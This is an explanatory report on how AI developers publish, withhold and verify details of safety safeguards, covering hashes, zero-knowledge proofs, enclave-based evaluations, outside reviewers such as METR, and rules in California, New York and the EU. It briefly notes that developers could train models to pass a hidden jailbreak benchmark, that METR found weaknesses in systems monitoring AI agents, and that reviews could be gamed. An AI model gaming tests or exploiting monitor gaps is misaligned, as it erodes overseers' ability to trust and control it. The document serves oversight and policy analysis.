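A published commitment may encourage rivals to match it, if only because they can no longer call it impractical. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how leading companies could use their position to establish such norms. There is some evidence that public comparison leads companies to disclose more. For the 2024 transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several developed internal procedures for preparing their reports.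 But the organisers had asked for those reports and discussed them with the companies for months, and their persistence probably contributed more to the improvement than companies copying one another.

Companies can also follow each other in lowering their standards. Anthropic's framework in 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. Google DeepMind's newer framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If several companies have such provisions, one company lowering its standards gives the others grounds to do the same.

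Reputation is another reason to take some publications seriously. Spence restricted his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy. Large AI developers publish often, so readers can compare their earlier claims with what later came out. A developer whose earlier reports proved accurate deserves more trust than one with a single impressive document, although a record of honesty about public products doesn't guarantee honesty about internal ones.

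A document can improve its publisher's image and also teach readers something. Anthropic benefits when people read about its classifiers, but Superagent's developers, who read Anthropic's 2026 paper for practical reasons, could still learn from it how to build a probe. Anthropic's motive for writing the paper didn't affect whether the method worked.

### Questions to ask about a release

*Beneficence Signaling* proposes judging a signal partly by how easily someone could send it without doing what it is supposed to show. That is a good first question to ask about a safety release, and the questions below help to answer it. The quoted wording is invented.

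| Question | Signs of an informative release | Signs of a release that is mostly a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Could a careless company have written it? | It contains results that come only from real testing | It needs only a good writer |
| Could someone prove its claims false? | "The filter refused 0.3% of harmless requests in March" | "We test our filters rigorously" |
| Which systems does it cover? | Named models, with a statement about internal use | "Our models" |
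| Did the safeguard cause the improvement? | The same model with and without the safeguard | A new model compared with an old one |
| Does it include bad news? | Failures, costs and false alarms | Only successes |
| What has the company promised? | "We will stop deployment if this test fails" | "We may consider further steps" |
| Can readers see what is missing? | Marked gaps with a reason for each | No mention of gaps |
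| What can another builder do with it? | Copy a method or avoid a mistake | Agree that safety matters |

Bad news is useful evidence because a company that cares only about appearances would rather leave it out. But it isn't conclusive, since a company can admit to a small fault to seem frank about larger ones. Promises need rechecking after each revision, preferably by comparing the old and new versions.

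Anthropic's January 2026 classifier paper does well on most of these questions. Cunningham and colleagues name the model the system guards, give a refusal rate for real traffic and explain the weaknesses of the earlier design. Another developer can use that explanation without trusting Anthropic, because the developer can run both designs on its own model. A customer has to take the refusal rate largely on trust, since the conversations behind it are private.

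Willison's post about the two-model pattern gave builders a design they could use, even though it would score badly on several questions. It has no test results, names no deployed system and makes no promises. Questions about evidence and promises matter most to someone who has to rely on the publisher's own system, and Willison wasn't asking anyone to do that.

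## Ways to share or vouch for withheld details

A developer that won't publish a safeguard's details can show them to selected readers, publish a mathematical check on them, or let a trusted outsider inspect them and report. Biologists had to work out how to share dangerous details with selected readers more than a decade before AI companies did.

### Two bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the methods. The papers would have become conceptual-only releases. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the methods would have received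 them separately.

Nobody had a system for sharing the details only with approved readers. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and what to do if a reader passed the details on. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this harder. Countries where H5N1 was infecting birds and people also had a strong claim to the details, because their laboratories could look for the same mutations in local samples.

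The board reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It did so partly because there was no workable way to share the details with restrictions, and partly because the revised papers gave it a clearer picture of the viruses' danger and the research's benefits. The case shows how hard it is to set up restricted sharing in a few months when two finished papers are already awaiting publication, but it doesn't show that restricted sharing is impossible.

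### A library for vetted readers

In October 2025 *Science* published a study, led by a team at Microsoft, of whether the software that screens DNA orders would recognise dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. The software missed some, and its suppliers updated it before publication. The paper describes the problem and the results, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation, holds the sensitive data and code.

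Under this tiered access system, readers who want the withheld material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want it. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement about how they will use the material. IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it is, so a reader can receive one part without the rest. The plan also allows for the release of material that is no longer sensitive. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the arrangement.

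The flu researchers had none of this, but their problem was also harder, because flu laboratories all over the world might have needed details of the mutations quickly. Relatively few companies and researchers work on DNA screening, and most can wait for an application to be approved.

More readers also mean more chances of a leak. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking the material (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 10% with ten readers and about 63% with a hundred. Kerckhoffs made the same objection to ciphers that too many people had to keep secret. Vetting makes each reader less likely to leak the material, but nobody can take back a file that somebody has copied.

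Tiered access lets vetted readers judge whether the withheld material is any good. The general public can't judge it directly and benefits only if some of those readers check the work and are free to report what they find.

### Sharing within the industry

AI companies can also share details with each other, since they face many of the same attackers. Anthropic, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and government laboratories developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic uses it on conversations with Claude. The company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

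Anthropic could not have judged this risk well alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Outsiders know from the NNSA's involvement that nuclear weapons experts helped decide what the classifier should catch, but they still don't know how well it performs now or what it misses.

Anthropic hopes that other developers will use the approach to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Each would then get the sensitive knowledge from the government rather than from other companies. A small developer might learn the approach but still struggle to get the agency's time. A forum of large companies also does little for developers outside it, or for the public, unless its members publish some of what they learn.

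MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, has written down more exactly who may see what. Its October 2026 benchmark measures how well eight downloadable models keep refusing dangerous requests when someone tries to get around their safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, divide the material as follows:

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Kept for authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
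|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | Exact prompts, templates and code |
| Scoring | The stages, the scoring guide and the measured error rates | The models that do the scoring, their instructions and thresholds |
| Results | An overall grade for each model, and results by type of harm for all models together | The complete record of prompts, responses and human judgements |

The consortium hides the attacks for two reasons. The attacks might help people misuse models, and a developer that knew the test could train its model to pass without making it safer. The second reason would apply even if nobody wanted to misuse models, and it is why an examiner can reasonably keep secrets from the company it examines.

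Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause. This didn't always lead them to withhold more. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish such results in future. It withheld them this time because they weren't precise enough. The benchmark used only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and its automatic scoring still made too many mistakes.

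An auditor could check all this against the stored records. So far, outside scrutiny has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations. That is better than no review, but a reader who distrusts MLCommons would want a reviewer from outside the consortium.

### Sealing a document with a hash

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its string, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

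A developer that wants to seal a document adds a long random string to it and publishes the hash of the two together:

$$c = H(\text{random string} \,\|\, \text{document})$$

When it is safe to release the document, the developer publishes it with the random string. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. If the two match, the developer hasn't changed the document.

The random string prevents attackers from guessing a short secret. If a company hashed only a filter's threshold, such as 0.62, an attacker could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which hash matched.

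In 2026 Anthropic published hashes of reports on software vulnerabilities whose details it was still withholding. Once the reports come out, readers can confirm that Anthropic had already written them when it published the hashes. To date the reports, readers also need an independent record of when the hashes appeared. The hashes don't prove that the reports are true, because a report of an imaginary vulnerability can be hashed too.

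A company could also cheat by sealing ten different predictions about its filter's error rate and later revealing only the one that came true. To rule this out, it would have to say in advance how many documents it had sealed and when it would open each one.

A company could publish a hash of an AI safeguard's rule set or test plan before testing starts. An inspector who later received the document could then tell whether the company had rewritten it after seeing the results. But the inspector would still need access to the running system to check whether it followed the rules.

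### Proving a fact without revealing the reason

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it can show that a claim about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Google used one in a 2026 paper on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects websites and cryptocurrencies. Its researchers had worked out how a future quantum computer could break this cryptography with fewer resources than expected. They wanted to warn defenders without publishing the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer would carry out.

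A proof of this kind works roughly like this:

1. The researchers publish a hash of the secret circuit, so that they can't swap it for another.
2. They write a public program that counts the circuit's operations and checks its answers on many test inputs. The hash determines the inputs, so the researchers can't pick easy ones.
3. They run the program on the secret circuit. Special software produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and that the circuit passed.
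4. Anyone can check the proof with public software, without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs would pass 1,000 random tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A cheat could keep making trivial changes to the circuit, each producing new test inputs, until one version passed by chance. Running several thousand tests makes that impractical.

The proof covers only what the program checks, which is that the researchers have a circuit of the stated size that does the calculation. It doesn't cover engineering estimates, such as how soon anyone will build a quantum computer to run the circuit or how many physical parts that machine will need.

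An AI developer could in principle prove that a secret classifier had caught 95% of the examples in a public test, but producing such a proof for a large model takes a lot of computing. The harder problem is that no program can check whether a safeguard is good enough. Someone still has to choose the test, and people who disagree about whether it resembles real attacks will disagree about how much the proof shows about the safeguard.

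### Tests in which both sides keep secrets

An evaluator may also want to keep its test questions from the developer, as MLCommons does, while the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run the test while keeping both the questions and the model private.

Their method depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory. Even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and certifies it, so the chip can sign statements that nobody else can forge. The test then proceeds in four steps:

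1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the result. Both sides check the hashes against the software they expect. This check is called attestation.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, along with the code each needs. They can hide parts of their code from each other if software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
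4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and gives the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

Trask and colleagues tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model, using questions that MLCommons had never shown to any model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on independent auditing, handled the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2 and five rows of data. The enclave increases the amount of computation by less than 5%. The team found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the technology.

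The pilot did not meet the full design. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too long, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an exact copy of the operating system to confirm its hash, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. And Google's own service verified the chip's signed statement.

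Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify that the cloud was working properly. The method is supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. A test on another company's computers would be more reassuring to an evaluator who was worried about Google. Google employees also wrote much of the paper, along with people from AVERI and MLCommons.

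Attestation shows which software ran in the enclave, but customers may be using different software. The test would also miss a fault like the 128-token bug in Anthropic's prototype unless the developer put the surrounding software in the enclave too. Still, the method suits safeguards quite well, because an evaluator could test a filter without seeing it or revealing the attacks to the developer.

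### Reviewers who can read everything

Many questions about a safeguard, such as whether a company has overlooked a threat, require someone to read the evidence and make a judgement. Government testers did some of this in 2025. Anthropic has since added outside review to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks.

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It may remove passages for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for each, which its May 2025 safeguards report didn't do.

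Outside reviewers receive the full report except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence and reasoning, whether the stated reasons for redactions are good, and whether anything missing from the public version matters to their disagreements with the report. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information, but they may otherwise criticise Anthropic freely. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there.

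Anthropic must get such a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Either Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission, can decide that a report is that heavily redacted. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to avoid scrutiny or pick a friendly reviewer.

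The definition may have a gap because it concerns redactions, and a company that never puts its evidence in the report has nothing to redact. Much of the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 report was never included in it.

Reviewers have been willing to disagree in public. In its May 2026 review of that report's section on automated research, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the section's conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's survey of its staff was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk. A reader of the public report could have suspected this, but METR had seen some of the unpublished evidence.

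METR carried out a pilot review for Anthropic in 2025, described in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and saw both the redacted and full drafts. But in a statement about the pilot, METR said its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Reviewers who rely on a company to tell them what evidence exists can't easily notice evidence it leaves out.

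### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers may be better able to vouch for withheld details if they work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. They can come across evidence on their own and question the people who produced it, which most reviewers can't do. But they have no legal right to be there, as bank examiners do, so their access lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

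Shorter visits have already been useful. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which METR staff tested the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Both uncovered new weaknesses. The page also reports that earlier in the year attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so each company's security depends partly on the evaluator's.

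METR's independence also matters to anyone relying on its word. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR would lose that access if companies stopped inviting it, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

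### An assessment with most of its best evidence missing

A separate METR project shows what a trusted reader can tell the public when the company controls the evidence. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided data on training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

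Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. The public has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but they can't see it.

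The agreement did protect readers by letting METR say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing, according to METR's note on the redactions, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. METR also included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how large the gap is. METR made redactions in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 too, but its employee Lucas Sato could list them and say that none had affected the conclusions.

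Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In Bostrom's terms, the explanation would be an idea hazard. Because the safety and commercial reasons support the same redactions, an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

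The public still learned something from METR that it couldn't have learned from Anthropic's own publications. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration, as KSL also reports. A reader who trusts METR can correct for this without seeing the data, but learns much less about what caused the speedup or whether it will continue.

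### A secret weakness in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose.

The announcement concerns an attack rather than a safeguard, but outsiders face the same problem of deciding how much to believe about something they can't see. Statements from several governments and companies support the claim. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms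 now in use, but gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

These statements make it very unlikely that the companies invented the discovery. The British confirmation is stronger evidence than another company's would be, because the agency has its own experts and nothing to sell. But The Record reports that the US had briefed the British agency, so the two governments' statements may not be fully independent. Both governments agree that there is no immediate, widespread threat, but their statements give little other information about how serious the weaknesses are.

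Both companies are now moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. This is also evidence, because the move is expensive and a company that didn't believe its own warning would have little reason to make it.

Governments can have mixed motives for keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may gain from a weakness that isn't disclosed. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

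Some kinds of attack would be easy to prove publicly. Someone who can break RSA, for example, can factor a large number chosen by others. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, and the factors reveal nothing about the method. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a similar point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). When an attack is complete and runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code to see whether it works. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is much harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

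Anthropic had met this difficulty earlier in the year. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that Claude took about a week to develop a better attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If the new weaknesses are also theoretical speedups, the companies can't demonstrate them by breaking something. They could still publish a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did, or at least a hash of each write-up, but the joint statement includes neither. A hash would have let readers confirm later what each company knew by December, without revealing anything now.

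Independent experts could also examine the work in private. In November, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which reviews newly found weaknesses and advises on how to disclose them. According to Sen, in *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, Anthropic showed the group a different set of results, on lattice cryptography, before publishing them. If such a group publicly assessed the December findings, readers would also have a judgement from people who work for neither the companies nor an intelligence agency.

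Clement Delangue, chief executive of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, objected that defenders need openness to adapt (Anews, *Hugging Face CEO calls AI encryption warning risky, scary*, 2026). In this case they can do a good deal without it, because governments had already approved post-quantum standards that don't share the weaknesses. An engineer can install the replacement without knowing what is wrong with the original. Defenders rarely have a replacement ready, however. A company told only that some AI filters had a serious secret flaw wouldn't know what to change.

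Even here, secrecy makes it harder to decide what to replace first, and an organisation that can't upgrade everything at once may spend its first year replacing the wrong system. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove many older methods, without indicating which ones the discoveries affect. It allows larger versions of some established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had warned in November that uncertainty about what AI can do to widely used cryptography "does real damage", partly because it could lead people to abandon methods that are still sound.

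## What law and engineering practice require to be published

Microsoft voluntarily deposited its sensitive data with IBBIS, and Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. Laws in California and New York and a code in the European Union now set a minimum for what the largest AI developers must publish. These rules mostly cover policies and summaries of test results, and require little about how safeguards work. They differ most in whether a regulator sees the full version of what developers publish.

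### California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

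A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the capability levels it considers dangerous, its measures against catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that weakened its framework, as xAI did in 2025, would now have to justify the change publicly.

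A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only the basic facts. California doesn't require anyone to publish an architecture or an algorithm, so Anthropic's classifier papers go well beyond what the state requires.

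A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the full text for five years. The permitted grounds don't include unfinished analysis, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting its May 2025 safeguards report.

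SB 53 doesn't require developers to give any regulator the unredacted framework. The attorney general could presumably demand it during an investigation, which may be why developers have to keep it. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. The public can't obtain the summaries or the incident reports under the state's public records law.

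The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement breaks the law but doesn't face it.

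A large developer can face the same penalty for not following its own framework. This makes published promises more believable, but it may lead developers to make vaguer ones.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after an amendment brought it closer to California's law. Its grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year rule are the same as California's. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the framework requirements as using the same language too, but they differ slightly. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could use those words to reject a vague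 framework.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, introduced in March 2025, required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The version that legislators passed that June also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see the protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The final rules on publication don't include this right of access. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

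New York may still supervise companies more closely than California does. A new state office, DIGIT, can add publication requirements by regulation, and large developers will pay its running costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks. Registration has opened, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

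The federal government has opposed such laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could override these laws.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

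Under that chapter, a company gives its framework to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. It also gives the office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Both must be unredacted, unless national security law requires otherwise. The public gets only summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies may remove anything that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to mark what they removed.

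However, the published summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the safeguards. This requirement is the closest any of the three sets of rules comes to requiring a conceptual-only release.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code, for companies that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public framework | How the developer approaches ten subjects | The same subjects "in detail" | A summary, where necessary |
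| Public report on each model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | The same | A summary of the results and safeguards, where necessary |
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of removals | Required | Required | Not required |
| Holder of the full version | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The AI Office as well as the developer |
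| Maximum fine for misleading statements | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines in the last row apply to misleading statements to the public, while the EU's fine, set by the AI Act, applies to misleading information supplied to the Commission on request. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose it since August 2026. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a fine of 3% would be €600 million. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless developer, such a fine would make bluffing a regulator not worth the risk, even if the chance of being caught were small.

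EU law therefore requires companies to disclose more to the regulator, while the American state laws give the public more information about what is missing. A regulator with the full text can check whether a removal was justified, but a reader in California or New York gets only the company's reason and cannot verify it.

Auditors may eventually fill some of that gap. The Paypers reports that an Illinois law taking effect in 2027 adds independent audits of compliance. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one further California law creates a framework for such audits, and another creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence.

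### Gaps that nobody has to mark

The state laws require companies to explain redactions, but this duty doesn't cover information that was never in the document. Anthropic's own policy has the same gap. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 shows how much a company can leave out this way.

OpenAI uses the 20-page framework, which has no marked redactions, to comply with both California's law and the EU Code. In California, the published document is the framework itself, so state officials start with the same text as everybody else. In the EU, it is the public summary of a fuller document, which the Code requires OpenAI to give the AI Office.

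| Subject required by SB 53 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples |
| Measures against catastrophic risk | A commitment to "appropriate" measures, with a mention of classifiers, automated detection and human review |
| Use of outside assessors | A statement that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' views |
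| Security of unreleased models | Encryption, approval by several people, logging and limits on outgoing connections |
| Response to incidents | The stages of detecting, investigating and reporting an incident, but not the internal plan itself |
| Changes to the framework | A yearly review, and a public log of material changes within 30 days |

The tiers give readers a fairly good idea of what OpenAI is worried about. At the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, a model can help someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat. OpenAI also describes testing models against preset performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it doesn't publish those levels, so readers can't predict which test result would cause it to act.

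OpenAI describes its security more specifically here than its safeguards against misuse. It discloses that it encrypts its models in storage and in transit, but not what its classifiers look for, how they work together or how often they fail. It refers readers to the system cards that accompany its models, which contain some of these details. SB 53 requires only summaries in the system cards too.

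The framework probably satisfies the wording of California's law, which requires a company to describe how it approaches each subject. Parts of the framework would be harder to call a description "in detail". New York's officials could also ask how often outsiders test the safeguards, or who can decide to release a model despite a bad result, without requiring anything that would help an attacker.

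### A private test in Washington

Governments also have to decide how much to publish about their own tests. In August 2026, the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting the most powerful models for cybersecurity risks. It wants companies to submit these models 30 days before release. Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products.

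AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. The Semafor columnist shared some of their doubts but defended the decision for two reasons. First, he argued that there is little to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He compared this to aviation in the 1920s, when flying was dangerous and took decades of research and regulation to make safe. Second, he argued that cyber capabilities require secrecy and that early access would give the government a head start on them.

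The second argument justifies hiding the test tasks and some of the results, but not which risks the government assesses, who makes the decision or what happens if a model does badly. Companies outside the discussions need to know those things, and an attacker gains little from them.

The comparison with early aviation is an argument against secrecy. In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which required the government to investigate civil flying accidents and make their causes public. At the time, people knew even less about how to certify an aircraft, and publishing the causes helped them learn. If the White House's methods are immature, they would probably benefit from outside criticism.

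### Safety documents for reactors

Nuclear regulators have had much longer to work out which documents to publish. A company that wants to build a new type of reactor in Britain can ask regulators to assess the design before anyone chooses a site or applies for permission to build. The law doesn't require this Generic Design Assessment, but several designs have gone through it. It usually takes four or five years.

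The company has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the reactor will be safe, with the evidence for each claim. If it claims that the reactor will stay cool after a power cut, for instance, the case has to explain which equipment would do the cooling and why a single fault couldn't disable all of it. The documents then go to two audiences:

1. The regulators receive the full safety case and can demand more evidence.
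2. The company puts a version on its website, without commercially confidential material or details that could help someone attack the plant.

Anyone can comment on the public version, and the company has to reply. The regulators see the comments and replies. At the end, they publish an assessment, including the problems that a future operator would still have to solve. They also publish the principles they use to judge safety cases, so readers can check whether the regulators followed them.

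The United States became more secretive after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took its whole website offline that October and put material back only after reviewing it. In 2004 it closed its online library for another review. Licence applicants can still ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets, but they must justify the request and normally supply a public version. People who want to challenge a licence can sometimes see sensitive documents if they show that they need them and agree to keep them confidential.

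A 2009 NRC rule produces something very like a conceptual-only release. It requires designers of new reactors to study what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The licence application, which the public can read, describes the features that would keep the reactor safe, such as thick walls or widely separated pumps. The designer keeps the study, from which an attacker could learn much more, but NRC inspectors can examine it.

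Secrecy meant to stop attackers can also hide accidents. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the leak could have started a nuclear chain reaction, which could have killed a worker. The plant made fuel for the US Navy, and the NRC was withholding documents about the plant under a policy adopted in 2004. The public didn't learn of the leak until 2007. Local residents had an obvious interest in knowing about it, and news that it had happened would hardly have helped a terrorist.

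### What AI regulators could borrow

The British practice of giving the regulator everything and the public an edited version would suit AI safeguards well. The EU Code comes close, but its public version is a summary rather than an edited safety case. An edited safety case is more useful to outside experts because it keeps the argument intact and lets them see which claims rest on missing evidence. If the edited version also marked each removal and gave a reason, as under the state laws, readers could tell whether a gap was a security precaution or a weakness in the argument.

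Britain's process for public comments on reactor designs would work less well for AI safety designs. A four-year assessment makes sense for a reactor because its design changes little after approval, but Anthropic replaced the architecture of its classifiers within a year of publishing the first version. A regulator could invite comments on an architecture that a company expects to use for several models, instead of holding up each release. It would also need enough specialists to judge the answers. Britain's nuclear regulator charges companies for its experts' time, and New York plans to charge large developers in a similar way.

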